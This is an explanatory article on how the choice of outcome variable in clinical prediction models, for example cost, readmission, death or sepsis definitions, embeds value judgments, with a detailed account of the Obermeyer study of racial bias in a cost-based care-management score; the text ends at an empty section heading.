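# Value judgments in the choice of outcomes for clinical prediction models

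## What does a clinical prediction model predict?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses known characteristics of a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or that something will happen to them later (a prognostic model). Some models are short equations that a doctor can work out on a web page, while others run inside a hospital's electronic records and recalculate every few minutes. Doctors use them to decide whom to test, monitor or treat, and health systems use them to decide who gets extra support. Someone must choose what a model will predict before it can be built, and because the predictions guide care, that choice affects who receives it.

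Researchers produce thousands of new clinical prediction models a year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for reporting such models. Familiar examples include EuroSCORE II for heart surgery, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for fractures caused by osteoporosis.

### How a score becomes a decision

The people using the model need a rule for acting on the number it produces. If places are scarce, they can rank patients by score. A programme with 200 places then takes the 200 patients with the highest scores, and only the order of the scores affects who gets a place.

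When the number of places is not fixed in advance, a threshold is more common. *Making predictions under interventions* describes how doctors in British primary care consider offering a statin to patients whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10% on the QRISK model. The American cut-offs are lower. Under the 2026 cholesterol guideline, which Khan and Eaton summarise in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, drug treatment is recommended from a ten-year risk of 5% and is reasonable from 3% after a discussion with the patient. The American risk estimates come from a different model and count somewhat different events, so the British and American percentages are not directly comparable.

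Alert software repeatedly checks a patient's score against a threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model from the records company Epic. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each adult in hospital a score from 0 to 100 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians did not see the scores during the study. At a cut-off of 9, which balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have flagged about a fifth of all hospital visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess nearly nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

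### Constructs, proxies and labels

Suppose a hospital's managers want to know how good their care is. Quality of care is a *construct*, something a decision-maker wants to know but that no record contains directly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this case to show how organisations fall back on a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that takes the construct's place. Hospitals often use readmission as a proxy for quality of care, and cost has been used as a proxy for medical need.

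The *outcome variable* is the exact quantity the model predicts, say "readmitted to any hospital within 30 days of discharge". Those 30 days are the *horizon*. A *label* is the value for one patient: a woman who came back on day 12 has the label 1, and a man who came back on day 31 has the label 0. (Machine-learning researchers often use "label" for the event as well.)

Whether an outcome variable is a proxy depends on what it is used for. Death within a year is close to the construct itself when a doctor wants to know who is likely to die, but it is a proxy when a hospital wants to find patients who would benefit from palliative care.

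Researchers test models mainly for discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate patients who have the outcome from those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. For sepsis, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed it had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely predicted values agree with observed ones. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every hundred patients with a predicted stroke risk of 10% should have a stroke. In Dutta's study, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so readers could not treat the scores as probabilities.

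A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration. Halving every patient's predicted risk, for example, ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. A milder case appears in real data on PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups reports a C index (a relative of the AUC for outcomes that unfold over time) of 0.764 for White patients and 0.773 for Asian patients. Mean calibration, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.84 in the White group and 1.18 in the Asian group. The equations ranked patients about equally well in both groups, but overestimated risk in one and underestimated it in the other. This error would not affect a ranking within either group, but a fixed treatment threshold would select too many people in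 one group and too few in the other.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging models mainly on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, which is whether using the model improves decisions on average. Discrimination and calibration compare predictions with the outcome variable, not with the construct it is meant to measure, so a model can do very well on both and still be a poor guide to what the hospital wanted to know.

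### From a clinical aim to a column of data

In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise developers to start by writing down the model's intended patients, outcome, setting and user, and the decision it will inform. Turning this description into data is harder than it sounds, because health records have no outcome column. They contain dated events, such as prescriptions, diagnosis codes and blood tests.

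*Design matters in patient-level prediction*, by Reps, Ryan and colleagues, goes through the conversion for stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The builders choose a target population, in this case patients newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Each patient's index date is the day of that first diagnosis, which represents the moment when a doctor would use the model. Everything in the record up to that day can serve as a predictor. The builders then search the record for a stroke between one day and five years after the index date. Patients with a recorded stroke in that window get a 1, and all others get a 0, including any whose stroke nobody diagnosed.

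The date from which a model predicts can matter a great deal. Reps and colleagues rebuilt a published dementia model that had been developed by starting with people who had dementia and looking back from their diagnosis, a date no doctor knows in advance. When tested on ordinary visits, the rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.560, barely better than chance. A version developed by looking forward from a visit had an AUC of 0.897. The two versions also used predictors from different periods, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap. In a parallel test on type 2 diabetes, the two approaches had almost the same AUC.

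### Five choices inside one outcome

Model developers choose which event to predict, how to identify it in the records, over what period to count it, how to combine it with other events, and what treatment to assume. Each of these choices can change a patient's predicted risk.

PREVENT estimates three kinds of cardiovascular risk: the risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), which means heart attack and stroke; the risk of heart failure; and the risk of total cardiovascular disease, which covers all of these. American guidelines differ in which one they use. The cholesterol thresholds above refer to ASCVD, whereas the 2025 blood pressure guideline sets its threshold for medication at a 7.5% ten-year risk of total cardiovascular disease. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated that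 a woman with average risk factors reaches that threshold at 68 and a man at 63. The woman's total risk is higher than her ASCVD risk at every age, so the correct figure for her "cardiovascular risk" depends on which outcome is meant.

Researchers must then decide what counts as a heart attack in the records. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator*, a study of people with rheumatoid arthritis, counted a heart attack or stroke if it was either a main or a secondary diagnosis at discharge. It counted heart failure only if it was the main diagnosis. This stricter rule was meant to make each recorded case more likely to be a true new one, but it misses some real cases.

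Sepsis shows how far such rules can move the results. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same model scores:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

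The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, yet its AUC was highest on SEP-1, under which fewer than half as many patients had sepsis. Agreeing on a single definition would not solve the problem. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found that small differences within Sepsis-3 had large effects on predictive performance.

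Some labels also depend on a clinician's earlier decision, because a definitive diagnosis may exist only for patients the clinician chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem in models that predict heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms. Model builders also often split a score into two categories. Efthimiou and colleagues give the example of a depression score eight weeks after starting a drug, which becomes "remission" or "no remission". They object that the split discards information and that the cutoff is often arbitrary.

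Outsiders can seldom check any of this. Collins and colleagues ask authors to define the outcome and its time horizon, explain why they chose it, and say whether it was assessed the same way across social groups. But *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* found that only 18% of 444 models from 2015 to 2019 came with the list of codes that defined their outcome.

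The horizon is easier to report, and 84% of those models did so, but it is also a choice. A model of death after surgery can predict death within 30 days, death within 60 days, or length of survival. For statins, the new American guideline added a thirty-year horizon for people aged 30 to 59. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), about 8 million untreated adults of that age have a ten-year risk of 3% or more. Another 16 million fall below that threshold but have a thirty-year risk of at least 10%, so the longer horizon brings them into consideration for treatment without any change in their health.

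Model builders often combine several events into a *composite outcome*, which occurs as soon as any one of them does. In total cardiovascular disease, for example, a non-fatal heart attack and a fatal stroke each count as one event. One reason to combine events is to account for a *competing event*, which prevents the outcome of interest from occurring. A patient who dies at home on day 10 cannot return to hospital on day 20. The data may record that patient as 0 for readmission alone, the same as someone who recovered fully, but as 1 for "readmission or death". Composites can also include treatments. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes one that counts cardiovascular death, heart attack and any procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery.

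The treatment assumption is the easiest of the five to overlook. Some patients in any dataset start treatment after the index date, and the treatment changes what happens to them. Van Geloven and colleagues worked through the possibilities with data on 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. Let T be the time to death and V the time to transplant, both in years. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the ten-year figures are:

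| Question | Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received transplants | P(T ≤ 10), with V set to infinity | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants as common as in the data | P(T ≤ 10) | 43% |
| Death before any transplant | P(T ≤ 10 and T < V) | 34% |
| Death or transplant, whichever comes first | P(min(T, V) ≤ 10) | 95% |

The model behind these figures is deliberately crude, with only age and type of dialysis as predictors, but the figures differ because the questions do. All four could appear in a leaflet as "your ten-year risk", although the last one counts a successful transplant as an event. Van Geloven and colleagues report that, for five of 16 published models of death on dialysis, the developers did not say how they had handled transplants.

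The gap matters most when the prediction is meant to guide the treatment in question. QRISK3, the current version of the British model, does not account for statins that people started during follow-up. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out that a patient may look low-risk because similar patients went on to take statins. A doctor who takes the figure as the risk without a statin will underestimate that risk.

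### One place, three patients

In a hypothetical case that combines these choices, a care programme has one free place and three candidates, and the hospital has a prediction for each candidate over the coming year.

| | Predicted cost | Risk of readmission | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | $40,000 | 15% | 10% |
| Patient B | $12,000 | 35% | 8% |
| Patient C | $9,000 | 10% | 30% |

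A gets the place if the hospital ranks by cost, B if it ranks by readmission, and C if it ranks by death. Every prediction may be accurate: about 300 of every thousand patients like C die within the year, and patients like A cost $40,000 on average. More data or a higher AUC would not resolve the conflict between the rankings.

A composite outcome does not remove it either. The risk of "readmission or death" is between 35% and 43% for B and between 30% and 40% for C, depending on how often both events happen to the same person. Either B or C could therefore have the highest risk, but A could not, because its risk is at most 25%.

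The table also doesn't show how much the programme would help each patient. Suppose it would cut A's risk of death from 10% to 5%, but C's only from 30% to 29%, because C has an illness the programme cannot treat. A hospital that ranked patients by their risk of death would then give the place to C, even though giving it to A would do more to prevent deaths.

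## Why is the choice of outcome a value judgment?

The managers of the hospital with one free place must decide whether to rank patients by cost, readmission or death. Suppose they agree that the place should go to the patient with the greatest medical need. That agreement doesn't get them very far:

1. Need has several plausible measures. One patient needs care because she may soon die, and another because he is in pain every day.
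2. Nobody can tell from the data alone which measure is right. Analysts can find out how far the measures agree and how well a model predicts each one. To find out which comes closest to need, they would already have to know what need is.
3. Each measure favours different people. Patients A, B and C each came first in one of the hospital's three rankings.
4. Whoever picks a measure therefore takes a stand on whose troubles matter most, even if they pick it only because it was the easiest to obtain.

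This does not make the choice arbitrary, because facts can count against a measure. If the managers learn that some patients cost little because they can't get to a doctor, they have a reason to drop cost as a measure, provided they think need is about health rather than spending. The choice matters less when the measures pick out nearly the same patients, which the hospital can check.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish two kinds of disagreement that people often confuse. People who agree on what a construct means may still disagree about the modelling assumptions used to measure it, whereas a disagreement about what the construct means is about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly, because the people a system affects can seldom follow a dispute in mathematical form.

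American care-management programmes, which give extra support to patients with complex health problems, raise questions of both fact and value. The programmes aim to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Many of their models are based on the assumptions that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and that patients with the highest costs have the greatest needs. The assumption about benefit is partly factual, and it is false for patients whose illnesses the programme cannot treat. It also involves an unstated value judgment about whether the sickest should come first even when they would gain less. Using cost to measure need is also more than a technical choice, because a patient's costs depend on access to care as well as on health.

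### Measurement error and thresholds

Measurement error is a different problem. Jacobs and Wallach explain it with height. If a person's true height is h, the nth reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in that reading. With an unbiased ruler the errors cancel out, and the average of many readings approaches h. Some errors do not cancel. Men on dating websites overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, but a researcher with a tape measure can find out by how much.

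Need has no tape measure. Averaging a patient's costs over ten years gives a good estimate of what the patient usually costs, and it brings the hospital no closer to knowing how much care the patient needs. In the stroke example, a patient whose stroke nobody diagnosed gets a 0, and everyone can agree that the label should have been 1. No such agreement exists on whether the model should have predicted stroke or death. (Even height involves some choice: standing height may matter less than sitting height for someone who uses a wheelchair.)

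Setting a threshold is also a value judgment, because it trades missed cases against false alarms. But moving the threshold changes only how many patients the hospital selects, not how they are ranked. With a threshold of 20% on the risk of death, the hospital selects only patient C, and with a threshold of 9% it also selects A. Because B has the lowest risk of death, any threshold that selects B also selects A and C, and the hospital can rank B first only by choosing a different outcome to predict.

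### Can scientists report probabilities and leave values to others?

Rudner (1953) made a version of this argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that scientists must make value judgments because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. It takes more evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term from Carl Hempel.

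Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A single verdict of safe or unsafe would not suit both of them, but the scientist can report the probability, which the vet and the doctor will each combine with their own utilities (numbers for how good or bad each result would be).

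The same reasoning shows how a doctor could set a treatment threshold. Let p be the probability that a patient will have a heart attack, B the net good a drug does for someone who would otherwise have one, and H the harm it does to someone who would not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(B + H).

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm H, the doctor should treat when the patient's risk p is above 10%. A patient who minds the side effects more has a larger H and so a higher threshold, but p stays the same.

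Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but strengthens it and concludes that scientists who advise policy makers have to make value judgments for practical reasons.

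Clinical prediction models come close to what Jeffrey proposed. QRISK gives a probability, and doctors and guideline committees decide how high it must be before they act. His proposal works well as a way to keep scientists from setting the threshold. But someone must choose which outcome to predict before a model can estimate its probability, and Jeffrey's proposal doesn't cover that choice.

The answer was obvious for the vaccine because the vet and the doctor both wanted to know about active virus. But if the hospital's managers care about preventing deaths and the developers give them predicted costs, the managers can't apply their utilities, because they can't work out a patient's risk of death from a predicted cost. Developers can ease the problem by predicting several outcomes, but they still have to choose which ones to include. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools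 for Improving Cancer Care* (Bak, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) describes a European cancer project that plans to predict survival, side effects and sexual well-being.

Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that Jeffrey faces a further difficulty, because scientists run inductive risks while collecting and classifying data, long before they report a result. Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached different tumour counts. The seven pathologists who evaluated them in 1990, at the paper industry's request, disagreed about some of the growths and decided by majority vote. Counting doubtful growths as harmless rather than as cancers makes dioxin look safer. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after the 1990 count. Regulators who see only the totals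 cannot apply their own values to the doubtful cases.

Labels in health records have the same weakness, because somebody had to decide whether each doubtful case counted as sepsis. A model's probabilities depend on thousands of these decisions.

Inductive risk concerns the chance of being wrong, so it covers only part of the problem. Even if every label were correct and every prediction perfect, the hospital would still have to choose between cost, readmission and death. That choice is more like deciding which question to study, and Douglas notes that philosophers widely accept a direct role for values there. A defender of Jeffrey could say that the decision-maker should therefore choose the outcome, which would leave the scientist's own work free of values. This seems a fair answer, but it still requires somebody to make the value judgment, and it depends on that person being the decision-maker.

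### How teams settle on an outcome

The people who build the model often choose the outcome gradually. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how this happens during *problem formulation*, the work of turning a broad goal into a question that a model can answer by predicting a variable. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at an American company, where they followed a project to improve the "quality" of sales leads. The leads were people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and the company sold their details to dealers.

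The team decided that a good lead was one a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads and only as rough ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as one with a score above 500. The models predicted this little better than chance, and the company halted the project. An analyst who later explained the failure discussed how hard it is to tell one low credit score from another, but did not reconsider what makes a good lead.

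Each of these steps had a sensible reason. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely consider moral questions explicitly when they work out such formulations.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists, seven in healthcare and eight in education. They wanted an outcome variable that was valid, meaning that it measured the concept they were interested in, but also simple, easy to predict, usable in other settings and feasible with the resources they had. When a candidate failed on one of these criteria, they might replace it with another or combine several into one.

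A team that swaps an outcome because the model predicts it badly risks getting a high AUC on an easier question than the one the hospital asked. Guerdan and colleagues do not attribute all such changes to carelessness. Some of the improvised outcomes were good ones that nobody would have planned in advance, and teams sometimes dropped a project when no available outcome was suitable.

### Why accuracy tests miss the choice

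In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the gap between an outcome variable and its construct *target-construct mismatch*. They examined eight especially consequential systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about those people. A mismatch can arise because nobody can observe the construct, because the goal is vague, or because the construct has too many aspects for one variable to capture. Sometimes it arises because the developer and the public want different things. For example, police may want to issue more speeding tickets, while the public wants safer roads.

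Routine testing does not reveal the mismatch. Developers usually build the model on some patients' records, then compare its predictions for the other patients with those patients' labels. But the same process produced both sets of labels. Passi and Barocas point out that if this process mislabels patients, it does so in both sets, and the test does not show the model's mistakes.

The same thing happens when every label is correct but the outcome is the wrong one. Suppose a hospital wants to find patients who would benefit from palliative care, and its developers use death within a year as the outcome variable. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would benefit and 100 will die within the year, but only 60 are in both groups. The other 40 who would benefit will live for longer than a year with severe symptoms, and the other 40 who die will do so suddenly. Two imaginary models each flag 100 patients:

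| Model | Deaths found | Patients found who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts death perfectly | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Identifies benefit perfectly | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The developers test only how well a model predicts death, so they would keep the model that predicts death and discard the one the hospital wanted. Testing at another hospital with the same outcome would not change this.

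Analysts need information from outside the labels to detect the problem. Jacobs and Wallach recommend checks that social scientists use. A test of *convergent validity* compares a model's scores with an established measure of the same construct. A test of *predictive validity* checks whether the scores are associated with related facts that the model left out, such as how ill the patients are. Despite its name, predictive validity is not the same as accuracy on held-back labels. These checks can mislead if both measures share the same flaw. Two crime-risk scores that rely on arrests will probably agree, whatever they miss about crime. The palliative care developers would need some record of who benefited, and they would first have to decide what counts as benefit.

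Wang and colleagues conclude that this way of making decisions should be presumed illegitimate, and that developers should have to justify each use. Their case rests on seven objections taken together, and mismatch alone cannot support that conclusion. By their own account, some mismatch is almost always present, so useful tools must have it too, and doctors working without a model also rely on proxies. Mismatch does undercut a developer's claim to accuracy, since a model that predicts arrests well may still predict crime badly.

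### What happened in ten published projects

Developers sometimes know that their outcome variable doesn't match their clinical goal and use it anyway. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues investigated why in *Burying the Lead* (2025). They searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 on decision-support tools that use the free text in health records. The search returned 72 records, or 54 without duplicates, and screening left ten papers that described how the developers had built such a model. For each paper, they inferred the ideal outcome variable from the stated clinical goal and compared it with the one the developers used.

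Three of the ten papers had an invalid outcome variable. As Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge, this is very weak evidence of how common the problem is. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The papers also covered only one area of medical AI. The reviewers had no access to the full datasets and depended on what the developers disclosed, so the other seven papers may have had unreported problems. The study is more useful for showing how a mismatch comes about.

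In all three cases the developers started from the data they had:

| Aim | What the labels recorded | Why the developers used them |
|---|---|---|
| Sort ear, nose and throat referrals by the hospital's priority criteria | Past sorting, which did not always follow the criteria | Relabelling the records would have taken too much time and effort |
| Find undiagnosed depression in people with cancer | Diagnosed depression, so undiagnosed patients counted as not depressed | The substitutes they tried were not good enough |
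| Match people with low back pain to the best treatment | The treatment to which each patient was referred | They had no data on whether the treatment worked |

The back pain project is the clearest case of one outcome replacing another. The other two are closer to measurement error, because the developers knew which label would be right but could not get it for enough patients.

All three teams continued. According to Kernahan and colleagues, each project had other goals that the available data could serve, and these goals justified continuing. The referral and depression projects aimed to make decisions both better and faster. Their data could not support better decisions, so speed became the reason to continue. The papers did not discuss whether faster decisions were worth having without better ones, which is a question of value. The back pain team could still test whether adding text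 from the records improved its predictions, because that comparison works even with an invalid outcome variable. Publishing a new finding was a goal in itself, whether or not the tool helped any patient.

All three teams discussed the limitations in their papers, but their summaries were less clear. The depression paper's summary describes a model that identifies cancer patients at risk of depression, but doesn't mention that the labels covered only diagnosed cases. The back pain paper's abstract refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", although the developers had no record of which treatments had helped.

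## What happens when cost stands in for medical need?

Cost is the easiest measure of medical need to obtain, because insurers record every payment. American health systems have long used predicted cost to select patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of this practice at one large academic hospital. They had access, which outsiders rarely get, to a commercial model's predictions, inputs and outcome variable, and to the later health of the patients it had scored.

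The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race as an input. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year in the United States, according to industry estimates. The hospital's data covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received a prompt to consider enrolling them.

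### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients', and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. In earlier research, an HbA1c difference of that size was associated with a 30% difference in death rates.

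Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the score had excluded. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation that produced the 46.5% figure used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. It also replaced healthier White patients above the threshold only with sicker Black patients below it, never with sicker White patients. The figure therefore doesn't predict what a better model would do. When the researchers later trained a model to predict chronic conditions and ranked everyone by its scores, 26.7% of the top group was Black.

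### Why accurate cost predictions misjudged illness

Let R be a patient's score and Y the outcome of interest. Obermeyer and colleagues count a score as unbiased if patients of both races with the same score have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But the number of chronic conditions differed between the two groups at every level of the score.

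Both results hold because the same level of illness led to less spending on Black patients than on White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. To see how this distorts the score, suppose for simplicity that each condition adds b dollars to a patient's annual cost, and that Black patients cost d dollars less than White patients at every level of illness. A Black patient then has d/b more conditions than a White patient with the same cost. If d is $1,801 and b is $3,000 (an invented figure), the difference is 0.6 conditions. Predicting cost more accurately would not shrink this difference, because it exists in the costs themselves.

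Black patients cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were considerably sicker. The hospital therefore could not have spotted the problem from average spending.

The $1,801 gap falls to $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions, so more than a third of it reflects which illnesses people had. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the rest. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, and Black patients have reasons to trust the health system less. Doctors may also treat them differently. The hospital's data are not enough to separate these causes, but Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which fits late or missed care.

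*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a general definition of the problem. A proxy is biased if two groups with the same score differ in the construct it stands in for, even when the score comes from the best possible model of the proxy and that model uses each patient's race. Developers sometimes add race as an input, or fit a separate model for each group, to make predictions equally accurate for everyone. With a biased proxy, this can backfire. A cost model that used race would give Black patients lower scores than equally ill patients of other races, because their care costs less.

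### Three outcomes, one hospital

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested how much the choice of outcome mattered. They trained three new models on the same patients with the same inputs, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. One predicted "avoidable" costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The results below come from the one-third of the data they held back from training, and describe the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

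| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues call this kind of difference *label choice bias*. They test for it by comparing the Black share of the high-scoring group under two models, P(Black | R > t) and P(Black | R′ > t), where R and R′ are the models' scores and t is a cutoff that gives groups of similar size. If the shares differ, the choice of outcome has changed who gets selected. The test doesn't show which share is right, because it compares the models with each other, not with patients' true need.

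Switching the predicted outcome from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The selected patients' share of all spending fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, a drop of more than a quarter, which a hospital that cared mainly about expensive patients would notice. However, the selected group accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions, and its share of avoidable costs hardly changed.

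### Did doctors correct the score?

In response to the study, UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the commercial model, stressed that the score was meant to be one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The hospital's enrolment records make it possible to test this defence, because doctors chose most of the patients who entered the programme.

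Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores, at the same rates as in reality, and the resulting group was 18.3% Black. The difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have made the group 26.9% Black. Ignoring the commercial score and enrolling those with the worst predicted health overall would have raised the share to 29.2%.

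The enrolled patients were no sicker than those drawn at random in the simulation. They accounted for 3.3% of all chronic conditions, against 3.4% for the random group. Enrolment also depended on factors other than doctors' judgment, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Still, doctors' knowledge of their patients did very little to change the racial make-up that the score had produced.

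### Was cost the wrong outcome?

Total cost seems a poor outcome to predict even when the aim is to save money, though Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable because the programme was partly meant to do that. Care management can save money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. But on the evidence available in 2019, it raised spending on primary care and help at home and did not lower costs overall, although some programmes have since reported savings. A hospital that wants to save money should look for costs that better care could prevent. The avoidable-cost model found more of these than the total-cost model did, and 50% more Black patients. It still overcounts avoidable costs, because it includes every emergency visit and hospital stay, including many that no nurse could have prevented.

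A harder objection is that none of the three outcomes measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Even selecting patients by their predicted chronic conditions assumes that the sickest gain most, so it could fill the programme with people like patient C, whose illness the programme could not treat.

The blood pressure and blood sugar results partly answer this objection, because both problems respond to treatment. They suggest that the score was leaving out patients whom better care could help. But the study did not estimate which patients benefited from this programme, so it cannot show whether the top group should be 21% Black, 27% or something else.

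Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect way to measure health. A condition enters the record only if somebody diagnoses it, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor looks healthy by this measure too. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health is larger than 4.8 against 3.8. The count also gives every condition the same weight, so an underactive thyroid counts as much as heart failure. In this hospital, equal weighting probably made the gap look smaller, because thyroid disease was more common among White patients (9% against 5%), while kidney failure (7% against 3%) and diabetes with complications (7% against 2%) were more common among Black patients. Elsewhere, equal weighting could make the gap look larger than it is.

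A rival firm's results suggest that predicting cost does not always disadvantage Black patients. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two of their company's cost models on Medicare claims from 135,247 Black people and as many White people of similar age. Among the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients 21.7. (These averages are much higher than the hospital's because the firm used a far broader list of conditions.) Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided the problem because the models do not use a patient's past costs as an input and make little use of past procedures.

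*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives that explanation some theoretical support. It proves that extra inputs can make a model worse when its outcome is a biased proxy. If an input has a simple linear effect in the model, adding it is certain to do harm when, with the other inputs held fixed, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. The paper's main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. Past spending might work the same way.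 If two patients have identical diagnoses, the one who saw more specialists will probably cost more next year, but may be healthier because of that care.

The hospital's score was biased because Black patients there cost less than equally ill White patients, but the firm's data did not show this gap. Its Black and White groups had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), and the Black group cost more ($978 a month against $915). A cost model could hardly learn to underrate Black patients' needs from these records. Rode and Leida also had no laboratory results, and they acknowledge that their analysis misses undiagnosed illnesses. Their test is good evidence that the size of the bias depends on the population, and perhaps on the inputs, but weak evidence that leaving out past costs would have fixed the hospital's score.

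### What the manufacturer and regulators did

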